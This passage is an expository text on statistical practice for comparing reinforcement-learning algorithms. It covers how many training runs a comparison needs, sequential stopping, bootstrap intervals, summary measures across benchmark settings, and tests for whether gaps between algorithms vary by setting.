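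An interval based on the t-distribution narrows quickly at first, largely because its multiplier falls from 12.7 with two runs to 2.8 with five. It narrows slowly after that, but this doesn't mean five runs are enough. Whether an interval of 22% is narrow enough depends on how close the methods' results are.

On two of the tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and an agent pushing a block, the intervals were narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have more similar scores than the full set. With bell-shaped scores and t-based intervals, this would happen to a single method only about 4% of the time, and the figures for each task average over eight methods. A more likely explanation is that runs occasionally fail to learn, and the first three included few or no failures. Three runs can give a narrow interval simply because they miss these failures.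 *CRAX* gives such failures as the reason the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% after 20 runs.

### More runs, more maps or more evaluations?

A score can vary for reasons that more training runs are a poor way to address. Reveron-Fonseca used the repeated evaluations in his memory experiment, with its 64 test maps, to separate these reasons. For $n$ pairs of runs, $m$ maps and $k$ evaluations of each agent on each map, the variance of the average gap is

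$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run} \times \text{map}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}{m\,k}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{m}.$$

The run and evaluation terms are training and evaluation noise, while $\sigma^2_{\text{run} \times \text{map}}$ arises because different runs do poorly on different maps. The last term measures how much the gap between the algorithms varies from map to map. It matters only for claims about new maps, because both algorithms play the same 64.

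From these variances, Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many pairs of runs would give 80% power.

| Score | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after training | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Area under the learning curve | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of runs that "acquired" the task | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

More runs help most when the measure is success after training. Only 25% of the variance in the paired gap came from evaluation, so tripling the evaluations only reduces the number of pairs needed from 11 to nine. More evaluations help when the measure is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run acquired the task, because most of that verdict's variance is evaluation noise. Evaluating each run three times halves the number of runs needed, and replaying a saved agent takes much less time than training a new one. Even then, the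 verdict is an inefficient measure, because it needs 46 pairs while success after training needs nine.

**More maps** are needed when the claim is about maps in general. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of runs if the claim covers only the fixed set of maps, but 178 pairs if it extends to new maps. With 64 maps, the average success of the memoryless network alone is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, however many runs there are.

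Comparisons by area under the learning curve seem to need the fewest runs, but a point of area is not equivalent to a point of final success. The two networks differed by 25 points in final success and only 5.8 in area, so their difference was easier to detect in final success.

The smallest numbers in the table are also too low, because the formula behind them treats the spread as known. With three pairs, a paired t-test would detect a 20-point gap only about 38% of the time, and it needs about five pairs to reach 80%. For a 10-point gap, it needs 13 pairs instead of 11.

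Pairing runs by seed had almost no benefit here. The two networks' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The paired differences had about the same standard deviation, so the 11 pairs are roughly equivalent to 11 independent runs of each network.

### A gain that more training runs did not confirm

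GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two, played in matches of many rounds. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play and tested whether they improve when also rewarded for rounds that raise their estimated chance of winning the match. To compare two agents, they played pairs of matches, swapping the agents' teams between the two matches. The score is the share of pairs in which the new agent won both matches minus the share in which it lost both.

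Over 1,000 pairs of matches, one agent trained with the new reward scored 0.143 against the agent from the matching baseline run, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.183, and won about 57% of individual matches. But this interval accounts only for luck in the matches between those two agents. To find out whether the reward helps in general, Zou and colleagues compared five pairs of training runs, then five more under a plan they had fixed in advance.

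| Training runs | Average effect of the new reward | 95% interval | Runs with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.034 | −0.080 to 0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 to 10 | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |
| All ten | −0.030 | −0.084 to 0.025 | 3 of 10 |

(The average of the first two rows would be −0.011, so the pooled figure probably uses later evaluations of the first five runs.)

Three of the five early runs had effects of around 0.14 or 0.15, including run 1, which produced the successful agent. The other two had effects of −0.125 and −0.140. Some of this variation was evaluation noise. Run 4 had an effect of 0.155 over 200 pairs of matches, but −0.044 over 500 new pairs.

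Zou and colleagues set 0.05 as the smallest improvement of practical importance. The upper end of the pooled interval is 0.025, so the ten runs rule out an improvement of 0.05, but not a practically important loss. The second batch alone suggests that the new reward does harm, but its interval is suspiciously narrow. The effects in that batch had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, compared with 0.15 in the first. Evaluation noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.02, so the interval reflects almost none of the variation between training runs, which was large in the first batch. A few runs seem to have agreed by chance again, so the pooled interval is the safer summary.

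### How many runs a comparison needs

The required number of runs depends on the spread of the scores and on how far the true gap lies above the margin. Suppose each algorithm has $n$ runs with standard deviation σ, so the standard error of the gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To show that the gap exceeds the margin δ, the observed gap has to be above $\delta + z_1\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $z_1$ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test. The observed gap varies around the true one. For it to clear this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another $z_2 = 0.84$ standard errors higher:

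$$\text{gap} = \delta + (z_1 + z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\text{gap} - \delta)^2}.$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, $2(z_1+z_2)^2$ is about 15.7. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula gives these numbers of runs per algorithm.

| True gap | To show it exceeds zero | To show it exceeds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
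| 3 points | 44 | 393 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 |
| 8 points | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 4 | 7 |

The t-test has to estimate the spread, so it needs about one more run of each algorithm, and slightly more than that when there are very few runs. For paired runs, the variance of the paired differences replaces $2\sigma^2$.

A 2-point margin nearly triples the number of runs needed to confirm a 5-point gain, from 16 to 44, because only 3 of the 5 points lie above the margin. For many comparisons, the realistic options are therefore to look only for large improvements or to accept that the result may be undecided.

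The formula requires an assumption about the true gap. A gap taken from a pilot or an earlier paper is probably too large if the result was chosen because it was significant. With a 2-point margin, a researcher who assumes the 10-point gap from a small study will plan seven runs, when the true gap of 5 points requires 44. It is better to plan for a gap that would be important to detect. Gelman and Carlin warn that this can also be too optimistic, since the new method's true improvement may be smaller than one worth having. A researcher can protect against both mistakes by calculating $n$ for several plausible gaps before starting.

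### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

If the true gap is large, a plan for 44 runs wastes many of them. Testing after each batch and stopping when p falls below 0.05 would save runs, but it produces too many false positives. An ordinary test has a 5% error rate only if the data are tested once, and a researcher who stops at the first significant result never sees whether more runs would have made it disappear. If the algorithms are equally good, testing after each of several equal batches gives a false positive about 8% of the time with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain.

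One solution is to divide the 5% error rate among the planned looks. *AdaStop* does this with a permutation test. The researcher chooses the maximum number of looks, $K$, and the number of new runs of each algorithm before each look, $N$. At every look, the test compares the observed gap with the gaps produced by shuffling the algorithm labels within each batch. Each look has an error rate of at most $0.05/K$, so the total error rate stays at or below 5%.

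With two algorithms, five runs of each per look and six looks, each look is allowed a false-positive rate of 0.83%. Five runs of each algorithm allow 252 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value at the first look is 2/252, or 0.79%. The test can stop there only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. *AdaStop* reports such an early stop on HalfCheetah, where five runs each separated the algorithms SAC and PPO. On Hopper, ten runs separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 runs did not separate SAC from PPO. The paper describes SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, but the test cannot establish equivalence.

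*AdaStop* can also compare more than two algorithms while keeping the chance of any false positive at 5%. This guarantee is exact when the algorithms have identical score distributions, but approximate when only their means are equal. The paper therefore advises planning for at least 30 runs per algorithm in total ($N \times K \geq 30$), though the test may stop sooner.

*AdaStop* has no margin, but dividing the error rate among several looks at the data also works for minimum-effect tests. Suppose a researcher plans to test after 20, 40 and 59 runs of each algorithm, using a third of the usual 2.5% error rate in each direction each time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a true gap of 5 and a margin of 2, this plan has about 80% power and uses about 41 runs of each algorithm on average. A single test needs 44, only slightly more than that average, while the plan with early looks may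 take as many as 59. If the true gap is 8 points, the experiment stops after 20 runs of each algorithm about 92% of the time. Looking early helps mainly when the true gap might be much larger than the one assumed in the plan.

*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) aims to let researchers check a claim about a margin after every observation. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution of plausible gaps centred on zero and updates it with the data. The p-value works out as

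$$p = \frac{\text{probability that the gap is inside the margin, given the data}}{\text{probability that it was inside the margin beforehand}}.$$

The researcher stops and declares a practical difference when this value falls to 0.05. The paper argues that the false-positive rate stays below 5% however often the researcher checks the results, and its simulations, with up to 10,000 observations, are consistent with this. But the simulations include no true gap between 80% and 100% of the margin, and the guarantee fails in that range. After enough observations, the numerator nearly equals an ordinary one-sided p-value against the margin. If the true gap is just inside the margin, repeated checks therefore raise the false-positive rate as they would in any ordinary test.

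The method also assumes normally distributed observations with a known variance, which five or ten training runs don't provide. For comparing learning algorithms, it is safer to test the results at a few planned points and divide the allowed error rate among those tests.

Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated gap, even when the test is valid, because experiments stop early when the first runs happen to be favourable. If the size of the gap matters, the researcher can do extra runs after stopping and estimate it from those alone.

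### Screening first, then testing on fresh runs

When there are many candidates, it often takes the least compute to give each a few runs, keep the best and test those again with new seeds. Suppose a researcher has 20 variants of an algorithm and a baseline whose mean is already known accurately. Each variant gets three runs, and the standard deviation across runs is 5 points. If all the variants are actually equal to the baseline, the best of the 20 will appear ahead by about 5.4 points on average.

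The final test therefore has to leave out the screening runs. If the researcher adds 13 new runs to the three lucky ones, the winner still has an expected lead of about 1 point, with a standard error of 1.25, even though the true difference is zero. With 16 new runs, the expected lead is zero and the test keeps its stated error rate.

Screening the 20 variants with three runs each takes 60 runs. The final comparison adds 16 runs of the winner and perhaps 16 fresh runs of the baseline, which brings the total to 92. Giving all 20 variants and the baseline 16 runs each would take 336, and the 20 tests would need a correction for multiple testing. But screening with three runs can easily miss a good variant. If one of the 20 really is 5 points better, it comes first in the screening a little under half the time and is among the top three about 70% of the time. Sending three variants to the final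 test is therefore usually worth the extra runs, if the researcher corrects for doing three tests.

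## Averaging over many settings

Most papers test algorithms in many settings and report one overall number. Averaging reduces noise because the sampling errors in different settings partly cancel. If the scores in 20 settings are equally noisy, the standard error of the average gap is between a fifth and a quarter of the standard error in one setting. But the right standard error depends on which settings the claim is about.

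### These settings or settings like them

An average gap, like the gap on Reveron-Fonseca's test maps, can describe only the settings in the experiment or a wider population they come from. Someone choosing an algorithm for 20 known tasks needs only the average over those tasks. A paper that recommends an algorithm for robot control in general makes a claim about the wider population. Its 20 tasks are then a sample, and another 20 would have given a different average even with infinitely many runs on each task.

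Suppose there are $M$ settings with $n$ runs of each algorithm in each. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and τ the standard deviation of the true gaps between settings. The two standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{these settings}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{nM}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nM}}.$$

Adding settings shrinks every term, but adding runs shrinks only the terms that contain σ. The table shows the effect for σ = 10 points and τ = 8 points.

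| Settings | Runs of each algorithm per setting | SE for these settings | SE for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The last two rows use the same number of runs. For a claim about the population, ten times as many runs in the same 20 settings barely help, because the standard error can't fall below $8/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.8$. The standard deviation of the $M$ observed gaps, divided by $\sqrt{M}$, estimates the population standard error without a separate estimate of τ, because the observed gaps vary for both reasons.

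The population formula assumes that the settings are a random sample, but benchmark settings rarely are. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting environments equally in an average amounts to assuming that each is equally likely. Dropping some environments after seeing the results biases the average towards environments where the algorithms did well.

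The choice of settings can change which algorithm ranks first. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset instead of by trial and error. They ranked the algorithms on 57 continuous-control datasets, then on random subsets of them. With subsets of ten datasets, a different algorithm came first than on the full collection, on both of their overall measures, 25% of the time. This fell to 15% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. The rates would probably be higher for new datasets, because each subset is part of the collection it is compared with, and a subset of 25 is nearly half of it. Some published evaluations use no more than 10 or 12 datasets, and by searching through 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found sets of that size that put each of three different algorithms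 clearly in first place.

### Summaries that disagree

The mean is only one way to combine scores. In this invented example, two algorithms have two runs each in four settings, with normalised scores.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.3 |
| Algorithm B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.9 | 2.0, 2.2 |

| Summary | Calculation | A | B |
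|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the four setting means | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Median | Middle of the setting means (here, the average of the middle two) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | Average of the middle half of all eight scores | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Probability of improvement | Chance that a random run beats a random run of the other algorithm, averaged over settings | 0.375 | 0.625 |

B wins on the mean largely because of setting 4, which contributes 0.225 of B's 0.25 lead. A wins on the interquartile mean because this drops each algorithm's lowest two and highest two scores, which are the scores from settings 1 and 4. That leaves only settings 2 and 3, where A is slightly better. The probability of improvement includes all four settings but does not depend on the size of the gaps. B wins every pairing of runs in settings 1 and 4, and A wins three of the four pairings in each of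 settings 2 and 3.

A **performance profile** plots, for every possible score, the share of an algorithm's runs that exceed it, which avoids reducing the results to one number. In the example, 75% of A's runs and all of B's exceed 0.1. At 0.95 the shares are 38% and 25%, and at 1.5 they are zero and 25%. The curves cross twice, so B is ahead at low and high scores and A is ahead in between. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend these profiles, but note that with many tasks one curve is rarely above the other everywhere. Papers therefore still need a summary number, and it is best to choose it before seeing which algorithm it favours.

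### The stratified bootstrap

There is no simple formula for the standard error of an interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a version of the bootstrap that works for any of these summaries:

1. In each setting, draw as many scores as there are runs, with replacement, separately for each algorithm. In setting 2, for example, A's scores of 0.6 and 0.8 might become 0.8 and 0.8.
2. Compute the summary for both algorithms from the new scores, and take the difference.
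3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for most summaries.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest is the 95% interval.

The procedure is "stratified" because it draws runs separately within each setting, so the interval applies only to the settings tested. To cover a wider population of settings, the researcher also draws the settings with replacement before drawing runs within them. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for 55 Atari games, the intervals became much wider.

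The bootstrap's intervals are too narrow with few runs. Agarwal and Castro (2021) note in *RLiable* that pooling settings helps, since three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. In tests on real scores, the stratified intervals' coverage came close to the intended 95% with five to ten runs per game, while intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

Pooling only partly solves the problem, because the resampled scores within each setting still vary too little. For a mean, this multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs per setting, no matter how many settings there are. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per setting, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the interval's width by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ corrects this for the mean.

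The resulting interval works with a margin in the same way as the interval for one setting.

### What 100 runs showed on Atari

Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which agents learn from only two to three hours of play. Published results mostly came from three or five runs per game, and papers usually compared median scores. The team trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of these runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

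With five runs, the 95% interval for the difference in medians between two of the algorithms, SPR and DrQ, ran from −0.09 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is human performance. Medians from few runs were also biased, because noise in each game's average score changes which games fall in the middle. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a version of DrQ. In a comparison of SPR with itself, the medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs on each side.

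The larger experiment changed two published rankings. The algorithm OTR had a higher reported median than DER, but the new results suggested that DER may be better. CURL had also seemed better than DER, but the 100 runs gave strong evidence that DER was better. The CURL paper had reported the best of ten evaluations during training, which inflates scores. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

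The experiment took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time, which is too much for an ordinary paper. The authors instead advise reporting intervals and using the interquartile mean, which is steadier than the median. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 but the expected interquartile mean by only 0.006.

### Is the interquartile mean too forgiving?

The interquartile mean is steady because it ignores the top and bottom quarters of scores, but those quarters may contain whole settings in which an algorithm fails. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) make this objection about Atari 100k in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Scores there differ far more between games than between runs. In their averages over four earlier agents, the normalised score was 6.35 in Boxing and 0.014 in Seaquest. Removing the top and bottom quarters therefore mostly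 removes games rather than unlucky runs.

They also show that a good overall score can hide poor results on some games. The agent DIAMOND had the highest mean and led on nearly all the usual summary measures. But on the 13 games where earlier agents had done worst relative to people, it scored lower than every agent they compared it with. Its average on the other 13 games was 21 times its average on these.

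Lim and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean of the averages on these two halves, which stays low if either half is low. Averages of 1 and 10 give 1.82, while 5.5 and 5.5 give 5.5. This exposes agents that do well on only one half, but the split depends on how four particular agents performed, and Lim and colleagues' own new agent ranks first on the resulting measure. The measure is useful as a supplement but would make a poor standard.

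The interquartile mean can hide failed runs across many settings, as it can in a single environment. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one variant of the method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapse on the two hardest mazes. *SUN* cites this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which reports typical performance.

Jordan and colleagues (2024), by contrast, prefer the ordinary mean because it includes the worst results. In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues suggest another option, the average of the lowest quarter of scores. In the invented example, that average is 0.0 for A and 0.3 for B, so reporting it next to the interquartile mean would show A's failure in setting 1.

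### Can researchers afford to rank algorithms?

Jordan and colleagues wanted to know how many runs are needed for a trustworthy ranking. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen small environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-environment pair, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and checked whether the bootstrap intervals contained the true averages.

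The intervals became reliable only near 100 runs when the environments were weighted equally. (The paper's text gives 100 as the minimum, while a figure caption gives 50.) When an opponent chose the weights to make each algorithm look as bad as possible, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs, but mainly because they were so wide. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per environment.

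The experiments differ, which may explain why this looks much worse than the five to ten runs that were enough for Agarwal and colleagues. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, and divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithm–environment pairs. Such strict intervals depend on the extreme tails of the bootstrap distribution, which are hard to estimate from few runs. Some hyperparameters were also chosen at random in each run, which adds noise.

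Their estimate of the number of runs needed to find the best algorithm is probably too high as well, because they counted two algorithms as indistinguishable whenever their intervals overlapped. If both algorithms have the same standard error, their separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the observed gap is 1.4 times the size at which a 95% interval for the gap would exclude zero. Meeting that stricter standard takes about twice as many runs.

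Even half of several hundred runs takes too long when one run takes hours. Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm, and that more papers should include controlled tests of how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% such tests.

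Their own example compares two ways of exploring a small maze of four rooms. One gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the other starts episodes in rarely visited places. They measured how far the learned policy's expected return fell short of the best achievable from positions all over the maze, rather than only which method got the higher return. Over 100 runs, restarting in rarely visited places improved the policy across more of the maze. This suggests the method should help when, for instance, valuable states are hard to reach. But the experiment covers only one small maze, and they acknowledge that using a neural network could change the result. They therefore keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside the controlled experiment.

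The case for continuing to benchmark is that people have to choose algorithms, and understanding how a method explores doesn't tell them which one will score higher on their tasks. Even a wide interval helps answer that question because it shows which gaps the data rule out. If researchers publish the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues urge, others can add to the data later. The two positions are compatible in practice, because five runs per setting can support a claim about a large average gap but rarely a full ranking of eight similar algorithms.

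### Treating each setting as one observation

A simpler approach reduces each setting to one number, the observed gap, and tests whether these gaps tend to be positive or negative. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) made this standard for comparing classification algorithms. The sample size is then the number of settings, so the result concerns the wider population of settings.

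A paired t-test on the gaps is one option, but a single extreme setting can dominate it. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and uses the ranks instead of the sizes. His example compares a decision-tree algorithm with a version that tunes one parameter. Across 14 datasets, the tuned version is better on ten, worse on two and equal on two.

1. Rank the gaps from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Tied gaps share the average of their ranks.
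2. Add up the ranks of the positive gaps and, separately, those of the negative gaps. Split the ranks of zero gaps evenly between the two sums.
3. Compare the smaller sum with a published critical value.

The sums are 93 and 12. The smaller sum is below 21, the critical value for 14 datasets at the 5% level, so the difference is significant.

The sign test is cruder and only counts wins. If each side gets one of the two ties, the tuned version wins 11 of 14, which is significant at 5% according to Demšar's table. But that table uses an approximation, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Some researchers count a win only if it is significant on that dataset. Demšar argues against this because an algorithm that was slightly better on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, would almost certainly be better overall.

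The Wilcoxon test needs at least six settings to reach p < 0.05. Its null hypothesis is that the gaps are symmetric around zero, so the test may reject it when the average gap is zero but the distribution is lopsided. A researcher can test against a margin δ in one direction by subtracting δ from every gap, but the gaps then have to be on comparable scales.

**Independence** is the assumption that reinforcement-learning experiments break most easily. Benchmarks often contain several versions of one environment, such as a simulated walker that has to stand, walk or run. In their 2020 paper, Jordan and colleagues warn that such variants give one environment extra weight in an average. They also make a test overconfident. Suppose 30 settings are really ten environments in three versions each, and the gaps in versions of the same environment have a correlation of 0.8. The 30 gaps then contain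 about as much information as

$$\frac{30}{1 + 2 \times 0.8} \approx 11.5$$

independent ones. A test that treats them as 30 will produce false positives about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging the three versions and testing the ten resulting gaps avoids this.

Settings can also be related in less obvious ways. Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by who or what had generated the data, such as people, scripts or trained agents. Algorithm rankings agreed less between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes. Results on fifty datasets from trained agents may therefore be a poor guide to results on datasets recorded by people.

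### Two kinds of exploration noise

An average over many settings can also support the conclusion that two algorithms are practically the same. Patterson and colleagues used one to settle whether the type of noise that DDPG adds to its actions matters. The original DDPG used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive values are correlated, so a robot keeps pushing in one direction for a while. Later researchers replaced it with independent Gaussian noise and said this made no difference, but they published no evidence.

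In the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, the researcher runs every combination of hyperparameters a few times in every environment. To put the scores on a common scale, the researcher converts each one to a percentile, the share of all runs in that environment with a lower score. The researcher then picks the single combination with the best average percentile across environments and evaluates it with many new runs.

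For DDPG, Patterson and colleagues tried 36 combinations, running each three times in each of 28 simulated control tasks. They then ran the chosen combination 30 times per task with each kind of noise. The overall averages were so close that even the ends of the confidence intervals implied no meaningful difference. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better in 10 of the 28 tasks, which is compatible with chance (sign test, p = 0.18). Its advantage was large in only one task, where a walker has to run.

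The argument works like an equivalence test, but the authors never stated a margin, so readers have to judge whether the remaining difference is negligible. The conclusion also applies only to the average over these 28 tasks. The advantage in the running task may be real, or it may come from using one set of hyperparameters everywhere, as the authors suggest.

### When the average is zero

Suppose algorithm A is truly 10 points better than B in ten settings and 10 points worse in ten others. Each algorithm has ten runs per setting, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true average gap is zero, and the standard error of the observed average for these settings is 1 point. If the observed average is also zero, the 90% interval runs from about −1.6 to 1.6. Using an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, we would correctly conclude that the algorithms are practically the same on average.

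But they are not practically the same in any setting. The population standard error partly reflects this. It is about 2.5 points because the gaps vary so much between settings, and the corresponding 90% interval of −4.3 to 4.3 no longer fits inside the margin. Choosing the better algorithm for each setting would raise the average score by 5 points compared with using either one everywhere.

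## When noise across settings looks like a regime

Papers often use a coloured grid to show which algorithm is better in each setting. The researcher varies two properties of the environment, such as the amount of noise and the delay before a reward, and trains both algorithms at every combination. Each cell gets the colour of the algorithm with the higher average. A block of one colour in a corner then looks like a regime, a region of settings in which that algorithm is truly better, and it is usually easy to think of a reason why it would be better there.

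### Patches in a grid with no differences

Suppose the grid has ten rows and ten columns, and the two algorithms are equally good in every cell. Each cell's colour is then a coin toss. A row contains eight sets of three neighbouring cells, so the grid has 80 horizontal triples, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being entirely algorithm A's colour. On average, ten triples will be entirely A's colour and ten entirely B's, counting overlapping ones. About ten two-by-two blocks will also be a single colour. The patches grow if neighbouring cells share some of their noise, for example because they use the same test maps, or if the plotting software blends colours between cells.

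Testing each cell at the 5% level removes most of the colour, but about five false wins remain. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Each false win is equally likely to favour either algorithm, so the map has an 85% chance of showing at least one significant win for each. In about half of such grids, two significant cells touch at a side or corner.

Rare failures can also make a cell misleading. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model evolves new learning algorithms. One test task is MountainCar, in which a run either reaches the top of a hill, for a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. One evolved algorithm averaged −144.9 over ten runs, two of which failed. An earlier sample of three runs had included two failures and averaged −178.6. If 20% of runs fail, about one three-run sample in ten contains two or more failures. In a grid of 100 settings like this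 one, with three runs each, about ten cells would therefore make the algorithm look much worse than it is.

### Significant in one cell but not in the next

A change from significant to non-significant results between settings can look like the edge of a regime even when there is little evidence that the gap between the algorithms changed. Suppose A leads by 0.20 in one setting and by 0.08 in another, and each gap has a standard error of 0.08. The first gap is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not (p = 0.32). But the gaps differ by only 0.12, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.11$. The p-value for the difference is therefore about 0.29, which is very weak evidence that A's advantage depends on the setting.

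The general rule is the title of a 2006 article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It can apply even when the two p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most people would consider strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from experiments of the same size, they differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference.

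To test whether the gap changes between settings 1 and 2, a researcher should compare the two gaps directly:

$$t = \frac{(\bar{x}_{A1} - \bar{x}_{B1}) - (\bar{x}_{A2} - \bar{x}_{B2})}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{A1}^2}{n_{A1}} + \dfrac{s_{B1}^2}{n_{B1}} + \dfrac{s_{A2}^2}{n_{A2}} + \dfrac{s_{B2}^2}{n_{B2}}}}.$$

Statisticians call this a test for an interaction between algorithm and setting. The degrees of freedom come from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula with four terms instead of two. The test needs a lot of data. If the true change in the example were 0.12, detecting it with 80% power would take about seven times as many runs.

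Claiming that A is better in setting 1 and B in setting 2 requires a significant gap in each setting, in opposite directions. A significant change in the gap between settings isn't enough, because A could lead by 0.20 in one and by 0.02 in the other, and so be the better choice in both. If the researcher chose the two settings and the directions in advance, one-sided tests at the 5% level are enough, because the claim requires both to be significant. To claim that the differences are practically important, both should be minimum-effect tests.

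### Do the gaps vary at all?

With many settings there are many pairs to compare, and choosing the most different pair after seeing the results would produce false positives. Cochran's Q avoids this by testing all the settings at once. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is the same everywhere. With $M$ settings,

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{(\hat{\Delta}_i - \bar{\Delta})^2}{\text{SE}_i^2},$$

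where $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the observed gap in setting $i$ and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap, with each setting weighted by $1/\text{SE}_i^2$. If the null hypothesis is true and the standard errors are exact, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with $M - 1$ degrees of freedom, so it averages $M - 1$.

Suppose four settings have observed gaps of 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and −0.06, each with a standard error of 0.08. The average gap is 0.06, and Q is 5.6 (p = 0.13). These results are compatible with A having the same small advantage in all four settings, although a coloured map would show three wins for A, one of them significant, and one for B. Comparing only the largest and smallest gaps would have given p = 0.02.

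Q is unreliable when the standard errors come from few runs. If the runs in one setting happen to give similar results, the estimated standard error can be far too small, which makes that setting's term in Q far too large. With 100 settings and five runs of each algorithm, Q averages about 131 instead of 99 when all the true gaps are equal. The usual 5% threshold is 123, so the test would give a false positive in more than half of such grids. If the spread between runs is similar in every setting, the researcher can fix this by estimating one standard deviation from all the settings together. Otherwise, the researcher can set the threshold by simulating experiments with equal true gaps and the same number of runs.

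Q also has little power to detect a narrow regime. If the true gap in one of 100 settings differs from the rest by three standard errors, Q will be significant only about 16% of the time, because it also adds up the noise from the other 99. And a significant Q doesn't show where the gaps differ or whether any of them change sign.

### Two patterns that vanished and one that held

Sahu and Pandey withdrew a boundary they had claimed in an earlier draft. They had reported that no weight update could teach their website-operating agent to click a particular filter on a job site. They saw this as a hard boundary between skills that fine-tuning can teach and skills that need correction from outside the model every time. Their evidence was 0 successes in 14 trials, but those trials came from four attempts with several fine-tuning methods, so no method had more than one or two runs. They then repeated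 one of these updates in the five runs described earlier, and the success rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.86.

They then checked whether the size of the trainable part of the network, called its rank, determines which runs succeed. Rank 8 gave success rates of 0.57 and 0.00, and rank 64 gave 0.62 and 0.10. Two identically configured runs at rank 16 gave 0.05 and 0.86. With one run per rank, almost any trend could have appeared. They also withdrew a learning curve in which success rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. When they averaged over three draws of the training data, the success rates were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40 as the number of examples grew.

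Sahu and Pandey estimate that distinguishing two kinds of click whose success rates differ by 0.18 would take about 46 runs of each kind. With only five runs of each, they put both kinds in the same category of difficulty.

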